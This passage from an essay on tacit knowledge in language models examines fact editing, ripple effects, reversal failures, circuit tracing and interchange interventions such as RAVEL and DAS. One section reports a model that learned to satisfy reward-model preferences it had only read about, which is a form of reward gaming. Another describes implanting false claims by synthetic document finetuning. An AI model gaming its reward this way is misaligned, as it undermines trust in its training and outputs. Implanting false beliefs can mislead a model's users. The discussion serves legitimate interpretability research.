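Specificity remained high after single edits in these tests, but repeated edits interfered with one another. After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate fell to about 10%. If each fact had its own state, as in Syst or List, an experimenter could change 1,000 facts without this interference.

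*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also gives a reason not to assume that edited and learned facts take the same form. It describes how ROME's rank-one update can leave a recognisable trace in the weights, which can help to identify the edited layer.

Researchers still use ROME without first locating the fact in the network. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME mainly to GPT-2 XL and edits a software library's default layer instead of choosing one by causal tracing. That is reasonable if the aim is to change an answer, since Hase and colleagues found that tracing helps little in choosing a layer to edit. But it doesn't show whether the edited layer produced the original judgement.

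The models in all these experiments have at most eight billion weights. Because more recent models perform better, Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that they also have tacit knowledge, but better performance alone is evidence only of conformity.

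## Whether a changed fact carries over to its consequences

ROME's paraphrase scores cover only rewordings of the edited statement. But if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, the river through its city would also be the Tiber, and the local language would be Italian. An edited model might answer "Rome" to every rewording and still put the tower beside the Seine. Whether that mistake counts against a causal common factor depends on which questions belong to the dependent set *D*.

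### Where the dependent set ends

The right answer to a rewording depends on the edited fact alone, but many other answers depend on it together with something else.

| Type of input | Example | Before | After | What else the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Paris | Rome | Nothing |
| Reversal | The 330-metre iron tower in Rome is the | No right answer | Eiffel Tower | The tower's height and material |
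| Two steps, through the new city | The river through the Eiffel Tower's city is the | Seine | Tiber | Rome's river |
| Two steps, through another subject | The tower named after Gustave Eiffel is in | Paris | Rome | Which tower that is |

The result can depend on which kinds of question the test includes. Suppose an experimenter tries ten rewordings, two reversals and eight two-step questions, and an edit changes the answers to all the rewordings, neither reversal and two of the two-step questions. Coverage is 10/10 (100%) for the rewordings alone, 10/12 (83%) with the reversals added, and 12/20 (60%) for all the questions.

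Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, formally defined the wider set of consequences. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The "ripple effect" of an edit is the set of all facts that a model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit, and the edit's "severity" is the size of this set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it would change many other facts, such as the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer. Because the set can be very large, Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

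Some questions have no settled answer after an edit. If the tower is in Rome, Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it there, or someone may have moved it from Paris. The new location doesn't determine which of these happened, so it doesn't determine who paid for the foundations. An experimenter has to leave such questions out because she can't state the right output in advance.

Budding treats consequences as part of the evidence. In her example, a model is edited to place the tower in Berlin, and it then answers that a walk to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. This answer also depends on the gate's location, so it needs at least two common factors. A wrong answer could have come from a fault in either factor or in the connection between them. An experimenter can narrow this down by asking about the gate separately and keeping only the two-step questions whose second fact the model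 has.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't show that a model took two steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for the intermediate step.

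They first trained a replacement model, which uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in the MLP layers. Each feature is active for few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. For the Dallas prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, and grouped similar features by hand. A "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that raises the scores of capital cities in general. That group and the "Texas" group together raised the score for "Austin".

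Because this trace describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on Haiku itself, and found that damaging one part of the computation left the other part working. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features also became inactive, and Haiku's two most probable answers were other state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, its answers were no longer capitals.

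They then changed the intermediate state instead of damaging it. They found the features for California in a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the features for Texas. Haiku, which had given "Austin" a probability of 98% before the change, now answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places.

| Inserted place | City in the matching prompt | Strength of the inserted features | Answer | Probability |
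|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

In each case, Haiku gave the capital of the inserted place, though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The swaps are better evidence than ROME about how the model normally works, because they use features that the model activates for other prompts, while ROME searches for a value that produces a chosen answer. But Lindsey and colleagues made the inserted features much stronger than usual and set the "Texas" features to minus twice their original value. They suggest that features for places outside the United States need to be stronger because these places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

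The strength matters because the trace also showed a memorised shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas" and exists alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind in almost every prompt they examined. The swaps establish that the intermediate state can control the answer, but they don't measure how much it contributes when nothing is swapped.

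They also try five values of one variable on a single question, but coverage requires many. A common factor for "Dallas is in Texas" should affect answers about the governor, the flag and the neighbouring states as well as the capital. The "Texas" group also contains several features. One responds to Texan law and government, and Lindsey and colleagues note that this aspect may matter more in other prompts. If different features served different questions, the group would be a bundle relative to the wider set of questions, even though it acts as a unit for this one.

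Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to the specific examples they studied. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The replacement model reproduces Haiku imperfectly. It also copies Haiku's pattern of which tokens attend to which without explaining it, so the trace can miss whatever part of the computation determines that pattern.

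### Ripples from an edit

Haiku had learned about Dallas in training. To find out whether edited facts also combine with others, Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits, with 5,000 edits and questions about their consequences. Some edits add facts that had recently entered Wikidata, a public database. Others replace a true object with a false one of the same type, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. Their example of an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, shows the six things they test:

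| Criterion | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
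| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four criteria estimate coverage of a wide dependent set, and the last two estimate specificity. Subject aliasing tests alternative names for the subject, which CounterFact's rewordings leave out.

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods to five language models. The methods changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Later papers differ on which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two kinds of compositionality, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging.

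*RIPPLECOT* also reports that performance falls as the number of steps increases. Some decline would occur even if nothing were wrong with the edit. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get 81% of two-step questions right, 73% of three-step and 66% of four-step. Only a steeper fall suggests that the edited fact combines less well than other facts do.

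The way ROME works gives some reason to expect a steeper fall. It attaches the new location to the key that the model produces at the words "Eiffel Tower". A question about "the tower named after Gustave Eiffel" doesn't contain those words, so the model may never produce the key. A question about the river does contain them, but the new location may arrive too late to be used. For example, if the model finds a city's river at layer 15 and "Rome" reaches the relevant token only at layer 20, layer 15 runs too early to supply "Tiber".

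Cohen and colleagues got the best results in the benchmark by putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. The models then gave more of the right consequences than after any of the three kinds of edit, though still far from all of them. So at least part of the failure after editing comes from how the edit stores the fact, rather than from an inability to infer the consequences. A model can also move a stored fact into its own text by writing out intermediate steps. If it first writes that the tower is in Rome, the question about the river becomes a one-step question about Rome.

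### The same fact in reverse

Writing out steps helps less with a reversed question, because the model can't write down a name it has failed to retrieve. Meng and colleagues had found that a ROME edit to a statement about the Space Needle did not change the reversed statement. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that ordinary training can have the same limitation. They trained language models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

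In one test, researchers gave GPT-3 statements in which a description came before a name. GPT-3 supplied the right name about 97% of the time when the question also began with the description, but its score was close to zero when the question began with the name and asked for the description. The facts were invented, so GPT-3 could not have encountered them in the other order elsewhere.

Berglund and colleagues saw a weaker version of the effect with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. Text about Tom Cruise, for example, is far more common than text about his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Such differences in frequency make this comparison less controlled than the one with invented facts. The result also comes from a 2023 model, and later models may have been trained on more facts stated in both orders.

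Including reversals in *D* sets a requirement that even Syst might not meet. His rule for initial B takes him from a letter to a sound. To write down a word he hears, he needs to go from the sound to the letter, which he might do by another rule or not at all. An experimenter who changed the reading rule to "p" would still find a common factor for the 25 strings, whatever happened to Syst's spelling. Davies's definition concerns transitions from inputs to outputs, so a system can have a common factor in one direction only. If it had a separate factor for each direction, each would be systematic relative to its own pattern.

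As with ripple effects, models did much better when the premise was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues report that a model can reverse a statement that appears there. The models lacked a stored state that served both directions.

### Facts implanted by training

An edit to one statement may be a poor way to give a model a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with stating the claim in the model's prompt and with synthetic document finetuning, in which another language model writes many documents that treat a false claim as true and researchers train the model on them. To measure "belief depth", they tested whether the implanted claim affected related tasks, including estimates several logical steps away from it, and whether the model stuck to the claim when challenged or asked to examine it. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers,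 to compare the model's internal representations of implanted and genuine facts.

Direct edits and prompts did not implant claims deeply. The synthetic documents often did, and many of the claims then behaved much like facts the model had learned normally. But claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile and could be distinguished from genuine facts using the probes.

A model that answers correctly after training on documents may still not pass Davies's test. If the documents for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" also mention the Tiber and the Italian waiters nearby, training can change those answers one by one. List's copying process likewise changes every entry before anyone tests him. Only correct answers about consequences that are absent from the documents are evidence that the model combines the new claim with information it already had. Estimates several steps removed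 from the claim are more likely to be absent, but researchers still have to check the documents.

An intervention can test for a shared state more directly. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose training included documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have odd preferences, such as one for recipes that include chocolate. After further training taught the model to satisfy some of these preferences, it also began to satisfy others that it had only read about, such as by adding a rhyme about the task after a poem.

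A group of features represented the study's list of preferences. One of these was active in all 100 short dialogues that the researchers tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Suppressing the group had the following effects:

| Behaviour | Did training reward it? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
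| Urging the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The same kind of information thus contributed to poems, safety advice and civic advice, which vary much more than a set of rewordings. The evidence is incomplete because suppression doesn't give coverage scores and the figures come from single examples. Chocolate was a partial exception, since the strongest routes to "chocolate" as a soup ingredient bypassed these features, although strong enough suppression changed the answer to "vegetables".

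### What a missing consequence means

Davies allowed that tacit knowledge might not combine in inference with a person's other knowledge. For example, suppose an experimenter changes Syst's rule for initial B to "p", so that he reads BAT as "pat". If she then asks him which sound the letter B stands for, he may give the old answer, since the rule works only when he reads aloud. All 25 strings still depend on one state, so Syst has tacit knowledge of the new rule, but he can't use it as a premise.

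A network can likewise have a causal common factor for the tower's location but be unable to use it to work out which river the tower is near. High coverage of rewordings with low coverage of consequences is therefore compatible with tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but it counts against belief if Evans was right that a belief must be usable in many different projects.

The failure is also evidence about the original network. Many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and the Seine together, so a model could link them without going through Paris. If an edit changes the model's answer about the tower's city but not its answer about the river, one explanation is that the model had two separate associations all along, just as Haiku has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The tower's location would then be systematic relative to "questions about the tower's city" but not relative to "everything that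 follows from the tower's city". The other explanation is that the edit missed the state on which the river answer depends. Testing questions about what follows from the tower's city at several layers, and with states swapped in from other prompts, would help distinguish these explanations.

Because the test tolerates isolated states, an experimenter who defined *D* as whichever outputs happened to change would find perfect coverage in any network, even one that had memorised every prompt. She therefore has to choose *D* by the meaning of the inputs before she intervenes, and report the result relative to *D*.

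A single missed consequence is weak evidence that someone lacks a belief. A person may believe that a shop closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and still walk there. She will usually see the mistake if reminded of both facts, and the models in Cohen and colleagues' experiments also did better when the new fact was in the prompt. But she misses such consequences only occasionally, while the edited models regularly missed most kinds. This is stronger evidence that the edited state is not a belief.

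### Other standards for knowledge

Even if a changed fact carries over to all its consequences, the resulting state might not be knowledge. One reason is that people can know only what is true. An edited model can't know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, however many of its answers depend on the claim. It has at best a false belief, although interventions of this kind can find the causal structure that Davies describes.

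Another objection is that knowledge requires concepts. Budding explains that philosophers often treat knowledge as justified true belief with conceptual content, so knowing the capital of France requires some concept of France and of a capital. A state that merely raises the score for "Paris" need not involve either. Davies would answer that tacit knowledge requires only a tacit grasp of concepts, but a critic can reply that this gives up the feature that made it knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews standard definitions from philosophy, restates them so that they apply to language models, and identifies inconsistencies and gaps in how language model researchers use the word.

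Others require less than Davies does, holding that a system knows the facts if it reliably gives the right answers, however it produces them. We often attribute knowledge to other people this way, without examining their brains. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take a similar position on one kind of knowledge. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", defined by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have.

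Syst and List know the same thing by an ability standard. But a standard based on behaviour can also be stricter than Davies's, because it can include questions about the river. A model that answers that the tower is in Rome but beside the Seine fails those questions, even if its answers about the city all come from one state.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, combine internal and behavioural requirements. They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as belief-like:

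- Accuracy: it generally matches the truth.
- Coherence: the values it gives to related claims fit together.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its outputs.

The use condition comes closest to Davies's causal requirement, and an isolated edit does worst on coherence. A representation that puts the tower in Rome and the same tower in France is incoherent, however strongly it affects the output. Davies's test does not require uniformity. A network could have one common factor for the tower and another, built in an entirely different way, for the Brandenburg Gate, and still be systematic about both. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a belief-like representation should work the same way for towers, gates and claims unrelated to landmarks.

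## Changing one attribute of a city and leaving the others alone

Cohen and colleagues tested whether changing one fact in a model changes the facts that depend on it. Davies's test also requires that the rest stay the same. ROME's neighbourhood scores measured this for facts about other subjects, such as the Sacré Coeur, but facts about the same subject should be harder to leave unchanged, since the model retrieves them all from the same words. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test for such facts called *RAVEL* ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models"). A method does well if it can change a city's country inside a model while the model still gives the city's real language and continent.

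### Copying a country from Tokyo to Paris

RAVEL relies on interchange interventions, which copy the value of an internal variable from one run into another. Suppose an experimenter wants to give Paris Tokyo's country:

1. She runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and records the value of one internal variable.
2. She runs the model on a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the country of", and overwrites the same variable with the recorded value.
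3. She lets the model finish and compares its answer with a prediction.

When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, they made the inserted features stronger than usual. An interchange intervention copies the value unchanged.

The prediction comes from a causal model, a short description of which variables depend on which. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inner workings of language models, uses a simple causal model for cities. It has separate variables for the city's country, continent and language, and another for the attribute that the prompt asks about. The answer is the value of that attribute. Setting the country to Japan changes only the answers to questions about the country. If copying a variable's value in the network always has the same effect, that variable plays the role of the country. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)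 develops the general theory of such matches between a simple causal model and a complicated system. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how good the match is:

- accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer) / (all swaps)

The experimenter chooses two cities and three attributes. She tries to swap only the country, in both directions, and asks about all three attributes each time. The table shows what happens if she actually copies everything about the other city, the country and language together, or nothing.

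| Question | Predicted answer | Copies everything | Copies country and language | Copies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris's country | Japan | Japan | Japan | France |
| Paris's language | French | Japanese | Japanese | French |
| Paris's continent | Europe | Asia | Europe | Europe |
| Tokyo's country | France | France | France | Japan |
| Tokyo's language | Japanese | French | French | Japanese |
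| Tokyo's continent | Asia | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| **Accuracy** | | 2/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |

Copying nothing gets four of the six answers right, as many as copying both the country and the language, because four of the answers should stay the same. RAVEL therefore reports two scores. "Cause" is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the source city's, so it estimates coverage. "Isolate" is the share of questions about the other attributes whose answers stay the same, so it estimates specificity. Copying everything averages 50% across the two scores, and copying the country and language averages 75%. Copying nothing also averages 50%, so a method with that average does no better than leaving the network alone.

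### Eight hundred cities

RAVEL contains 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates that it handled best. The model answered 97.1% of these prompts correctly before any intervention, so a wrong answer after a swap is rarely due to the model already getting the original fact wrong.

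The researchers looked for each variable in the vector that passes between blocks of the model at the last token of the city's name. They used half of the cities to find the variable, a quarter to adjust the method and a quarter for the final test. In a separate test, they split the prompt templates the same way. Success on new cities or new wordings is evidence that a method has found more than a set of memorised cases.

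Even with one source prompt per city, 800 cities and 90 templates allow about 57.5 million swaps for each attribute. The tests used samples of about 15,000 swaps for new cities and 33,000 for new wordings. Such sampling is common practice, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

### Learning which directions to copy

The vector at the city's name has 4,096 numbers, and copying all of them would copy everything the model has gathered there about Tokyo. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a smaller set of directions that carries only one variable. If *n* is the vector for Paris, *n*′ the vector for Tokyo, and the rows of *W* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new vector is:

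*n* − *W*ᵀ*Wn* + *W*ᵀ*Wn*′

*W*ᵀ*Wn* is the part of Paris's vector that lies along the chosen directions. The formula replaces that part with the matching part of Tokyo's vector.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with Paris at (2, 1) and Tokyo at (1, 8), and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). Paris has the value 2 along this direction and Tokyo has 7. The swap raises Paris's value to 7 by adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves Paris to (5, 5). The new vector keeps Paris's value of 1 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). The swap changes both numbers but only one property, which is how DAS can separate variables that share the same units.

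DAS starts with random directions and tries swaps on the training cities. After each batch, it adjusts *W* to make the predicted answer, such as "Japan", more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. Ordinary DAS optimises only for a high cause score, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also penalises changes to the other attributes.

The experimenter has to choose how many directions to use. Huang and colleagues tried between 32 and 2,048 and found that using more generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolate score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many directions to use.

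A perfect match does not show that the directions form a single common factor. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect matches for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The entailment variable looks more like a bundle, because it could be broken down into smaller variables for the identities of the words. The equality variable could not be broken down into the things compared, as one would expect of a common factor.

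### What the swaps changed

For cities that the methods had not seen before, the average scores over all six attributes were:

| Method | What it copies | Cause (%) | Isolate (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Directions along which the vectors vary most, filtered by a classifier | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions from which a classifier can read the attribute | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
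| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, only a few of which are active at once | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Binary masking | Single units, chosen through trial swaps | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Multi-task masking | The same, with a penalty for other changes | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | Directions learned through trial swaps | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with a penalty for other changes | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

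The methods that learned from trial swaps did best. Being able to read an attribute from a vector was a poor guide to what the model uses. At layer 7, a simple classifier identified the continent of 96% of new cities. But when Huang and colleagues swapped the directions the adversarial probe found at layer 16, the continent changed as predicted in only 21% of cases.

No method found a variable that scored high on both changing the target attribute and preserving the others. When the target was the country, DAS changed 83.8% of the answers it should have changed but preserved only 30.1% of the others. The multi-task version changed 65.6% and preserved 82.7%. By Davies's strict definition, neither set of directions is a common factor for a city's country.

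All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they separated language from continent more easily. This shared pattern suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods. Multi-task DAS changed a city's language in 51.7% of cases with new cities, but in only 20% with new wordings.

Isolating an attribute was even harder for verbs. When principal component analysis chose the directions, the swaps changed a new verb's past tense in 95.3% of cases but preserved only 4.6% of its other attributes. Multi-task DAS preserved 88.4% but changed 1.2% of the past tenses. One explanation is that the model has no separate variable for each verb's past tense. It could get "sealed" from "seal" by a rule, so only replacing the whole verb would change the answer. A failure to isolate an attribute may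 therefore reflect an error in the causal model, which represents the attribute as a separate variable.

Averaged over all five types of subject, multi-task DAS scored highest, with 60.1% for new subjects and 65.6% for new wordings. Copying the whole vector scored about 40%. Huang and colleagues caution that they tested one model and copied from one token at a time, although a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

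Mueller and colleagues later repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only the country, continent and language of cities. Half of their prompts asked about the attribute that they had swapped, so leaving the model alone would score about 50%. DAS again did best:

| Attribute | Gemma 2, average over layers (%) | Gemma 2, best layer (%) | Llama 3.1, average over layers (%) | Llama 3.1, best layer (%) |
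|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 85 | 75 | 83 |
| Country | 57 | 67 | 58 | 64 |
| Language | 62 | 70 | 63 | 70 |

Mueller and colleagues see general evidence that the attributes can be separated. The evidence is fairly strong for continents but weak for countries, since a method could score 67% by preserving every answer it should preserve and changing only 34% of those it should change. Across the benchmark's tasks, sparse autoencoder features did no better than single units.

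### Must Paris stay in Europe?

A city's country determines its continent, so a Paris in Japan would be in Asia. If the model infers the continent from the country, successfully swapping the country would change both answers. RAVEL would count the new continent as a failure of isolation, but RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' benchmark for the consequences of edits, would count the same kind of change as a success.

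The disagreement is about whether the causal model should have the city determine its country and continent separately, or have the country determine the continent. The two models predict different answers when only the country is swapped, so the experiment could help decide between them, but multi-task DAS can't do so because it is trained to find directions that leave the continent unchanged. Time zones raise a similar problem. Many have names such as "America/Chicago", so changing the continent should also change the start of the answer.

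Language is a fairer test of isolation because a city's country makes some languages more likely but doesn't determine which one people speak there. For example, Montreal and Toronto are both in Canada but have different main languages.

### Too early and too late

Where the experimenter makes the swap matters as much as which directions she swaps. If she replaces the embedding of "Paris" with that of "Tokyo", she changes every attribute of the city, just as replacing the embedding of 7 changed every sum containing 7.

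A swap too close to the output has the opposite fault. The last layers contain something that raises the score for the word "Paris" whatever the question. If she makes it favour "Rome" instead, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but it also answers "Rome" when asked for the capital of France or the Trojan prince who ran off with Helen. She has found a factor common to all the cases where the model says "Paris", though the swap would still pass a test made up only of questions about the tower.

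RAVEL uses source prompts that need not ask about the target attribute, which guards against late swaps that only copy the answer the model is about to write. After "Tokyo is a large city", the model is not about to write "Japan", so copying its state just before the output would transfer some other word.

Another task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, answering multiple-choice questions, shows how easily a variable close to the answer passes the test. When the variable was the answer itself, copying the whole vector at the best layer gave the predicted result 100% of the time in both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This fell to 77% in Gemma 2 and 68% in Llama 3.1 when the variable was the position of the correct choice in the list, while DAS reached 93% and 91%.

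Attributes of cities seem to separate gradually between these extremes. In Llama 2, the directions that Huang and colleagues found in early layers did not generalize to new cities. From layer 8 onwards, swaps changed the country fairly often but left only about half of the other answers unchanged. By layer 16, halfway through the model, this share, the isolate score, had risen to about 80%.

### Waking an inactive path

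Copying a whole state puts the network in a condition that some real input produces, but copying only part of a state can create a mixture that no input would produce. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a partial swap can change the output through a normally inactive path, and called the result an "interpretability illusion".

For example, suppose a model represents each city with a vector of two numbers. The first is −1 for Paris and 1 for Tokyo, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every city, but the later layers would answer "Japan" if it were 1 and "France" if it were −1. The model gets the country from somewhere else. An experimenter who searches for a direction that changes the answer can find the diagonal, which combines the two numbers equally.

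Paris is at (−1, 0) and Tokyo at (1, 0). Copying Tokyo's value along the diagonal moves Paris by (1, 1), to (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model outputs "Japan". The swap copies information from a number that doesn't affect the output into one that the model never uses for this purpose. Makelov and colleagues show that the problem also affects sets of several directions.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, so a search for illusions may reject good explanations too. They also attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues had observed to how that team trained and evaluated the swaps. But they agreed that the examples had advanced the field.

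Wu and colleagues' first objection is partly right. Almost any useful direction has a part that later layers ignore, so that alone is not a fault. The fault in the example is that the part later layers use does not normally vary with the country. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the second number across cities before making any swap, or by copying the whole vector. Copying it would move Paris to (1, 0), so the second number would stay at 0 and the answer would still be "France". If a swap works along one direction but fails for the whole vector, the direction may have this fault.

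### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS can find only variables that lie along straight directions, but a network might encode information in other ways. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. In their example, they copy the variable from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, into the model as it adds 17 and 25. The answer should fall from 42 to 32. Accuracy was at chance in Gemma 2 and reached at most 65% in Llama 3.1. The researchers suggest that the variable may not exist, or that finding it may take a non-linear map, which can bend and rearrange the space of activations before the swap.

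*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that such methods substantially improved results on the benchmark's tests for locating variables. The higher scores are hard to interpret, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs. Their proof assumes that:

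- the possible inputs can be numbered, as pieces of text can;
- different inputs produce different states in every layer;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

List, who has memorised 125 pronunciations, shows why the result is plausible. A map could label each of his 125 states with three letters, so that the state for BAT becomes (B, A, T). The experimenter copies the first letter from DEN, which gives (D, A, T), and the map turns this back into List's state for DAT. List then says "dat", just as Syst would. The same works for every pair of strings, so accuracy is 100% and List appears to use Syst's rules, although those rules are in the map. The experimenter has again called 25 memorised entries one variable, this time by using a function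 to group them.

A linear map could not do this exactly if each of List's entries had its own unit. Copying D from DEN into BAT would have to produce DAT, and copying B from BAT into DEN would have to produce BEN. A linear swap could do both only if the difference between the states for DAT and BAT equaled the difference between those for DEN and BEN. But the two differences would involve different units, so they could not be equal.

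Sutter and colleagues also tested how far the problem arises in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In their task, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model should name the recipient. If the two people are Juana and Kristi, and Kristi is the giver, the correct answer is Juana. A non-linear map matched randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of the model's training. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

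The last finding supports restricting DAS to linear maps, as RAVEL does. But this restriction rests on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is not encoded that way. They also see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. An experimenter may miss a real variable by allowing only simple maps, or create one that wasn't there by allowing complex maps.

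Testing a map on new inputs catches one that has only memorised its training cases. This isn't enough if the new inputs closely resemble the old ones, since Sutter and colleagues' maps scored 100% on inputs held back from training. New cities are a harder test than new pairs of familiar cities. The experimenter can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the method also finds the country of Paris in the untrained copy, its success in the trained network is no evidence of knowledge.

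### Woodward's conditions

Budding addresses her doubts about such interventions in her dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025). She bases her criteria for finding causal common factors on the work of the philosopher James Woodward. She then evaluates two intervention methods and concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge.

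In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward asks when changing one variable, *X*, can show that it causes another, *Y*. Roughly, the action that changes *X* has to meet four conditions:

1. It causes the change in *X*.
2. It takes over from the usual causes of *X*, so that they no longer affect its value.
3. It affects *Y* only by way of *X*.
4. It is not correlated with any other cause of *Y* that bypasses *X*.

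Suppose *X* is the set of directions thought to encode a city's country and *Y* is the model's answer. Copying a value into *X* meets the first two conditions by design, because the experimenter now sets that value and the word "Paris" no longer determines it.

The fourth depends on how she pairs the prompts. Some of RAVEL's prompts begin with a worked example, such as "Toronto is in Canada". If she used Canadian source cities whenever the base prompt mentioned Canada, the model might answer "Canada" because of the example rather than the swap. Pairing sources and prompts at random avoids this.

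The third condition is harder to assess. The experimenter intervenes only on the chosen directions, so in one sense every effect passes through *X*. In this sense, even the swap along the diagonal and the swap of List's relabelled states meet the condition. Woodward's conditions concern how to change a variable once the experimenter has identified it, so they can't replace limits on how she identifies it.

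If *X* is instead the city's country, the condition matters more, because the directions might also carry information about the language, and the swap would then affect answers by a second route. The isolate score detects this if the model starts to answer that people in Paris speak Japanese, but it does not measure how much the language contributed to the new answer about the country. A model that inferred "Japan" from "Japanese" would get a high cause score even if the directions carried no information about the country.

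Cities that share a language but not a country can separate the two routes. Most people in both Montreal and Paris speak French, so the experimenter could copy from Montreal to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Canada if the directions encode the country, but still answer "France" if they encode only the language.

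## One fact asked in many wordings and languages

In Huang and colleagues' tests, multi-task DAS was much worse at changing the language a model gave for a city when the wording was new than when the city was new. A common factor in Davies's sense has to act regardless of the wording. Budding relies on English paraphrases that kept the subject's exact name. A fuller test would also include multiple-choice questions, misspelled names and prompts in Persian.

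### Neurons that vary with the wording

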